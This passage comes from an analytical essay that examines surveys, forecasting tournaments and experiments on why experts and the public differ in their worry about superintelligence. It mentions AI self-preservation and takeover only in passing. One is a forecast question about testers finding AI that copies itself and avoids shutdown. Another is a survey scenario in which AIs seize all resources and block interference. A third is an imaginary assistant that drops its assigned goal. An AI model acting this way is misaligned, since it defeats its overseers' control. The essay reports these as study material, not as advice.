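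People with the "tool" view were less familiar with AI safety research. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41 per cent of everyone else. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it.

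That is good evidence for the underestimation claim only if unfamiliarity caused the scepticism. People's views may instead explain their familiarity, because those who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also weak, at −0.23, which means that either one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other.

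A handful of safety researchers might have produced most of that correlation. They were about 9 per cent of the sample, and most came from the fellowship that funded the survey. (Their average answers are all whole numbers of sevenths, which suggests that there were seven of them.) They rated the statement that the risks are overstated about 1.75 points lower than other respondents did. Suppose they also scored two points higher on familiarity, and that familiarity had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 1.3. If there were no link at all within either group, the correlation across the whole sample would still be

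−(0.093 × 0.907 × 2 × 1.75) / (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.19,

where 1.19 is the standard deviation of the answers about overstated risks. The figures of two points and 1.3 are guesses, but they are reasonable ones. So the survey gives little reason to think that an ordinary researcher who learned about instrumental convergence would start to worry.

In Field's data, the concerned participants were also slightly less familiar than others with ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could suggest that they worry because they don't know how the systems work, but this explanation is no better supported than the one given for the sceptics' views.

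Fifty-one per cent of respondents expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge in advanced AIs, so at least 14 per cent must have accepted much of what instrumental convergence implies while knowing next to nothing about the term. Many AI researchers haven't studied the arguments for concern, as the underestimation claim predicts, but the sceptics who spent eight weeks on the collaboration remained sceptical.

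### Whether understanding changes their minds

Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The gap shrank by about 5 percentage points, almost entirely because of the change among the concerned participants. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, not counting one who corrected a typing error, and four lowered them. The sceptics' average fell slightly, from 0.54 to 0.46 per cent.

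Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but the sceptics had little influence on this change. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had just come out, and three of the six said they lowered their forecasts because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously. Only one gave a reason that sounds like something learned from the debate, which was a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

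Of the three predictions, this one failed most clearly, although the choice of participants made failure more likely. The sceptics had all kept their forecasts below 1 per cent in the tournament the year before, so anyone already persuaded by the arguments could not have been in the sceptical group. The study therefore shows that some well-informed people remain unmoved, but not how many others would have changed their minds.

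Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about what to conclude from the sceptics holding to their views. One said that a long argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade smart people with a good record of prediction. This reader added that superforecasters had little to lose by admitting to a 2 or 3 per cent risk, while safety researchers who changed their minds would have to give up the idea that their work might save the world. Another replied, in effect, that concerned people need longer arguments because they predict a break with the past, whereas a sceptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened.

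Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most evidence about skilled forecasting comes from geopolitical questions that settle within two years. Nobody knows how much of that skill carries over to questions about 2100, so it is uncertain how much the superforecasters' record should count.

Field tried something closer to an experiment, asking respondents to rate nine statements about AI, read a short text assigned at random, and then rate the statements again. In one text, Stuart Russell explained the fear that AI systems won't share human aims. Another was an old warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy about technology in general. The texts also included a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

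Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and no text had a clearly different effect from the others. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, so the survey could have detected only a large effect. Five minutes of reading is also a weak test of how understanding the arguments would affect people's opinions. Some readers objected to the texts' methods. One complained that a text offered "no evidence", and another that its writer had naively extended the line on a graph.

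### What the two sides dispute

If sceptics can know the arguments and expect very capable AI, their calm must come from somewhere else. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups had different expectations about four things:

- how long it will take for AI to have abilities far beyond those of humans in all relevant fields
- how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction
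- whether it would still be difficult for an advanced AI to kill everyone
- how well society will respond to the danger

The underestimation claim could explain why a sceptic thinks killing everyone would remain difficult, and perhaps why they expect a long wait. It does much less to explain disagreements about what an AI would want or how competent governments are, because people who think equally highly of intelligence can still disagree about either.

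The difficulty of reaching the last survivors explained only part of the gap. The median sceptic gave a 1 per cent chance that AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, about ten times the sceptics' figure for an existential catastrophe. The median concerned participant gave 32 per cent. The groups were much closer, at 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the concerned, when the question covered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as the loss of half the population or widespread misery. Several sceptics disliked being called that, and one said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

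Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and focused on those that would be answered by 2030. Their forecasts on these questions show what each group expected of AI by then.

| What might happen by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% |
| AI reaches a milestone in coding | 65% | 70% |
| AI writes academic articles and popular apps on its own | 20% | 5% |
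| AI writes AI | 10% | 2% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% |
| Evidence of misalignment (aims at odds with people's) appears | 40% | 1% |

The sceptics expected slightly more of AI than the concerned group did in mathematics and coding, and less in some other kinds of work. The groups disagreed far more about whether AI would show dangerous behaviour. The concerned group also gave an 80 per cent chance that the government would require tests before companies released their models, while the sceptics gave 10 per cent.

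Whether testers would find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown was one of the best questions for shifting both sides' estimates. If testers found these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate of the probability of catastrophe would rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer should, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

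The expected change is small partly because a consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If a sceptic saw a 20 per cent chance of moving up to 1 per cent, their estimate today would have to be at least 0.2 per cent (0.2 × 1 per cent). Someone at 0.1 per cent must therefore think a large increase unlikely, however open-minded they are.

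The sceptics also seem to have used a different standard of evidence. They were reluctant to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps but said that real demonstrations would shift their views. They tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly, while the concerned tended to start from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans reached their continents. Neither starting point is a failure to imagine intelligence, and both groups kept theirs through the eight-week project.

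*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI language models to look for the points of dispute in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. Two models separately broke each guest's remarks into conclusions and premises, adding premises the guest had left unstated, and another model combined their results. For existential risk, this produced 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The models then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and found 7,526 pairs with incompatible conclusions.

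Koçak and colleagues used the models to look for premises that contradicted each other in each pair. A difference counted as a root if it would remain after the other differences were settled. The researchers then compared the kinds of root they found with the kinds they would expect if people disagreed about every type of premise equally often.

| Kind of difference | Share of roots | Expected share |
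|---|---|---|
| Causal (how one thing leads to another) | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast (what will be true) | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual (what is true now) | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative (what is good or bad) | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The few remaining roots of disagreement were about definitions. LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they make different forecasts about whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. They also disagree about a causal question, whether many well-behaved AIs could contain the damage when one goes wrong. LeCun thinks they could, while Yampolskiy thinks an existential disaster leaves no second chance.

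The number of pairs makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because a single conclusion can appear in as many as 106 of them. Koçak and colleagues adjust for this and still find an excess of causal differences, somewhere between 6 and 17 percentage points. But all the speakers were guests chosen by one host. The models also had to supply at least one unstated premise for 76 per cent of the conclusions in the whole collection, and the speakers may not hold the premises that the models added. Two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers.

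The method also provides no way to distinguish a considered forecast from a failure of imagination. Ten of the optimistic speakers relied on the view that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Yudkowsky might say that some of them had never seriously pictured a superintelligence. Six of the optimistic arguments instead relied on the view that AI will lack dangerous drives because people design it, whereas animals evolved. That is a claim about an AI's aims, and a person could make it about a machine of any intelligence.

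### How forecasts of progress have fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. On four measures of that progress, experts had given an average probability of 24.6 per cent to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. One of these outcomes was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3 per cent chance.

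The group that worried less about AI had also underestimated its progress more, which gives some support to the version of the underestimation claim that is about speed. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the best individual forecasters were neither more nor less worried about long-term risks than the rest. These overall results are weak evidence on AI in particular, because many of the questions were about energy, weapons and disease. Forecasters also didn't underestimate every technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was.

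Forecasts have continued to lag behind AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a major unsolved problem in mathematics. Todd, who is worried about AI and expected faster progress than most, had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. Most forecasters, however, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

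Some concerned people instead overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI reaching superintelligence in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, so a year of progress in the scenario took about 18 months. They later revised the figure to about 75 per cent. Todd still counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, because most others predicted much slower progress than occurred.

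Underestimating AI's progress is different from underestimating its danger, as the question about mathematics in the 2023 collaboration shows. The sceptics gave AI twice the chance that the concerned participants did of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and it has now solved many. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 0.12 per cent if AI succeeded and 0.10 per cent if it didn't. The concerned participants' median was 20 per cent if it succeeded and about 24 per cent if it didn't. By these estimates, the mathematical results of 2026 should have changed neither group's view of the danger much.

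Faster progress weakens some reasons not to worry. Several sceptics had argued that AI would not become dangerous enough to cause extinction by 2100, or that people would have time to make it safe. Anyone who relied on those arguments should be more worried now than in 2023. But a sceptic who doubts that AI will develop goals hostile to people can accept that it is arriving decades earlier than expected and keep the same estimate of the risk.

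## What surveys and experiments show about the public

Sceptical forecasters can expect AI to outdo people at nearly everything and still feel safe, so intelligence alone doesn't frighten everyone, though it might frighten most people. Members of the public seldom have a career or reputation at stake in the debate about superintelligence, so their reactions may show more plainly what makes a machine seem threatening. The cause could be the machine's intelligence, independence or feelings, or something about the people themselves.

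### An assistant called Corion

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2026), Pauketat, Shank and colleagues ran four experiments with 2,702 American adults, after registering their hypotheses in advance. Every participant read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information.

Some people read that Corion was autonomous and could turn itself on at any time. When a cool breeze lowered the room's temperature, it turned itself on, dropped its goal of doing calculations and read about wind and heat instead. Others read that Corion could never turn itself on and stayed off until somebody needed a calculation. The researchers also varied whether Corion was sentient, meaning able to sense and feel. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze, and the non-sentient one felt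 nothing.

Participants then rated AI in general on two scales from 1 to 7, each the average of three items. The perceived harm items included whether AI may harm future generations. The caution items were about banning advanced AI, including a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans".

The table gives the effects on perceived harm as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. (For experiments 3 and 4, d comes from converting the published test statistics.)

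| Experiment | People | Effect of autonomy | Effect of sentience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | not varied |
| 2 | 256 | not varied | 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | none detected |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | none detected |

Describing AI as autonomous made it seem more harmful every time, but only slightly. With a d of 0.28, a randomly chosen reader of the autonomous version would give AI a higher harm rating than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 58 per cent of the time. With a d of 0.11, the figure is 53 per cent, where 50 per cent would be chance. The descriptions had a much larger effect on perceived autonomy, raising people's ratings of Corion's autonomy from 12 to 75 out of 100 in the first experiment.

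Sentience made AI seem more harmful only in experiment 2. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people who read only about Corion's feelings assumed it was also autonomous, and their ratings of its autonomy did rise by about 37 points. Experiments 3 and 4 told readers separately whether Corion was autonomous, and the effect of feelings on perceived harm disappeared. The news had also changed, since OpenAI released ChatGPT between experiments 2 and 3.

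The results for caution were less consistent. Autonomy never made people more willing to ban advanced AI. Sentience made them more willing in experiment 2, slightly less willing in experiment 3, and made no difference in experiment 4. People may not see why one office assistant's character should affect their opinion of AI-enhanced humans.

### Whether anyone has varied intelligence

Corion had the same skills in every version, so these experiments did not vary its intelligence. But readers may have assumed that Corion was more intelligent when it was described as autonomous. Their ratings of its mind, which covered analytical thinking as well as feelings, were about 28 points out of 100 higher with that description. This assumption could therefore explain part of the small effect of autonomy on perceived harm.

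A few other studies come closer to varying intelligence. Pauketat and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kitchens and Meier in which people feared an AI with both cognitive and emotional abilities more than an AI with only one kind. In Myers and Everett's pilot studies, optimism about AI's future intelligence also made AI seem more dangerous. Stein and colleagues found that people thought a complex AI was eerie with or without a human-like body, but thought a simple algorithm was eerie only when it had one. However, people can find something eerie without thinking it is dangerous.

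*Suspicious of AI?* began with a survey that measured how intelligent and autonomous 300 people thought AI was. The researchers expected perceived intelligence to make people feel threatened, and so more inclined to believe conspiracy theories about AI. The predictors in the paper's subtitle are autonomy and interdependence.

No published experiment seems to have described a machine as slightly, greatly or vastly more intelligent than people while keeping its aims, independence and feelings the same. Such an experiment would be a good test of the underestimation claim. If people are calm because they expect too little of superior intelligence, those who read about the vastly more intelligent machine should be the most worried.

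*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence from a national survey. In 2023, 63 per cent of American adults supported banning AI smarter than humans, and 69 per cent supported banning sentient AI. So most people are bothered by the idea of AI smarter than humans, and at least as many by the idea of AI with feelings. The comparison is imperfect, because a person might want to ban sentient AI out of pity for the machines.

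### Superintelligence among other worries

In October 2025, the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans to rate their concern about 16 possible problems with AI, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). *What concerns people about AI?* by Travis M. describes the study.

Superintelligence ranked 13th of 16 concerns. Misinformation came first, followed by scams and authoritarian control. Job losses, weaponised drones and students passing off AI's work as their own also ranked higher than superintelligence. Only low-quality AI content, relationships with chatbots and the suffering of AI itself ranked lower. Ratings in the middle of the list were close, so another sample might have put superintelligence a few places higher or lower, but probably not in the top three. Its average rating was still above 2, or "somewhat concerned".

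The study defined superintelligence as an AI that is far better than people at every kind of thinking and becomes powerful enough to change the course of civilisation, perhaps for the worse. Since people had just read this definition, those who rated superintelligence low can't have overlooked the possibility that it would be powerful. They may have doubted that it would ever exist, or thought of it as a problem for later.

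In an experiment that was also part of the study, about half the participants saw only a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the rest also read a longer description. Those who read the longer description of superintelligence were asked to imagine a billion AIs with identical goals, each smarter than the smartest human and able to do a thousand hours of research in a minute. According to the description, an AI told to make as much money as possible might take over every resource on the planet and stop anyone from interfering, and the description ended with the possibility that everything on Earth would die.

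Someone who believes the underestimation claim would want the public to read something close to this. Yet across all 16 problems, the longer descriptions raised average concern by only 0.14 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The typical participant's average was 2.63 out of 4, so there was room for it to rise. If those averages had a standard deviation of about 0.85 (a guess), the true effect could be anywhere from roughly zero to 0.3 points. The figure also combines all the problems, and the passage on superintelligence might have had more effect than the one on plagiarism. Still, the result is consistent with Field's finding that short texts about AI risk hardly changed the opinions of people who work in machine learning.

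Someone who worried about one problem usually worried about the others. The average correlation between pairs of the 16 problems was 0.48, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half the variation in the answers. A person's rating of superintelligence therefore partly reflects how they feel about AI in general, including fake videos and bad search results.

### What the polls asked

The share of people who fear extinction depends heavily on how the question is worded. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". Because the statement includes both "could" and "potentially", a person who thought the chance was one in a thousand might reasonably say they were concerned, and several of the sceptical forecasters might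 have said so too.

Pollsters get lower figures when they ask what is likely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. Perhaps they think that voting can't prevent extinction, or that it is a long way off. Or they may have said "likely" because it was an easy answer to give a pollster, without believing it from day to day.

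*P(doom) versus AI optimism*, a study of American attitudes, found that most people disagreed with the idea that AI will take over the world. (P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) This is compatible with both polls, because a person can be concerned that something might happen, think it unlikely, and reject the statement that it will.

Repeating a question is a better way to follow opinion. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on ...". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, the share of liberals who are concerned about this has risen from 42 to 61 per cent since 2023, while the share of conservatives has gone from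 45 to 44 per cent.

AI became far more capable in those three years, and both conservatives and liberals could see this. If greater intelligence were enough to alarm people, both groups should have become more worried. Something else must have affected them differently, such as their opinions of AI companies or of the politicians who support those companies. The change is also recent, since Clearer Thinking had found no link between politics and overall concern about AI less than a year earlier.

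Many people worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI pursuing aims of its own. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 per cent were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing so. The second group's worry is closer to that of the experts who see AI as an uncontrollable agent rather than a tool.

### Who worries more

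Surveys don't support the popular explanation that people fear AI because they don't understand it, or the claim by some concerned people that others are calm for the same reason. In Clearer Thinking's study, people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI had almost no relation to their concern. In March 2026 YouGov found that 41 per cent of Americans, and 43 per cent of those who had worked in the technology industry, were concerned that some technology would end the human race. However, these surveys measured general familiarity, and someone can know a lot about software without having thought about superintelligence.

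In *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) asked 159 Americans about the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts to improve itself. Women reported more fear than men, and a randomly chosen woman would be more fearful than a randomly chosen man about 63 per cent of the time. People without programming skills expected somewhat worse consequences than programmers did, but were not clearly more afraid. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a small difference in fear between these two groups.

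One item measuring fear asked whether people were concerned that AI would "surpass human intelligence and become uncontrollable". Someone who expects AI to surpass us but remain under control has no good way to answer. The scale can't separate fear of intelligence from fear of losing control, and the Corion experiments suggest we should keep the two apart.

Views of AI also vary with personality and culture. *P(doom) versus AI optimism* found that people had more favourable views of AI's large-scale effects if they were agreeable, emotionally stable, not lonely and comfortable with technology. Coelho and colleagues cite earlier research that linked negative attitudes towards AI with belief in conspiracy theories and distrust of corporations. Dong and Conway asked 10,000 people in 20 countries which traits jobs such as doctor and judge required, and how far AI could have those traits. Each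 country's answers helped predict how fears of AI in those jobs varied between countries.

Some people expect the world to end whatever happens with AI. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that nearly a third of 1,409 Americans in research led by the psychologist Matthew Billet said the world would end within their lifetime. The researchers measured how soon people expected the end, how much personal control they felt they had, and whether they thought the end would be caused by humans or divine forces and would be good or bad. They then asked about economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological dangers.

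UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* reports that people who thought that the end of the world was near and that humans were causing it saw greater risks and supported more extreme action against them. Those who thought divine forces were in control were less likely to support prevention. Believing the end was near went with more support for drastic action, although earlier researchers had suggested that people who expect the apocalypse care less about the future. The questions covered technology in general, so the study is only indirect evidence about fear of superintelligence.

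### What such correlations can show

Anxiety, loneliness and a tendency towards apocalyptic thinking account for only a small part of the differences in how much people worry about superintelligence. In Clearer Thinking's study, the correlation between spirituality and concern about superintelligence was 0.20, so spirituality accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation (0.20² = 0.04). A model with a dozen traits, including age, sex, education, politics and religion, accounted for only 8 per cent of the variation in overall concern. The link with anxiety might also arise because expecting a catastrophe makes people anxious.

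Even a strong correlation between personality and worry would show only which people worry more than others. If a researcher multiplied every respondent's estimated probability of catastrophe by ten, every correlation with personality would stay the same, although the new estimates would imply far greater danger. So we can't tell from a correlation whether anxious people worry too much or calm people worry too little. A critic could equally use such correlations to argue that neurotic people are too easily frightened by machines or that agreeable people trust them too much.

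A person's temperament can still affect how much their opinion counts as evidence. We learn little about AI in particular from the opinion of someone who expects disaster from the economy, the climate and AI alike, or from that of someone who has never worried about anything, though either person's arguments may be good.

To find out which temperament misleads people, researchers would have to compare the forecasts of anxious and calm people with what later happened.
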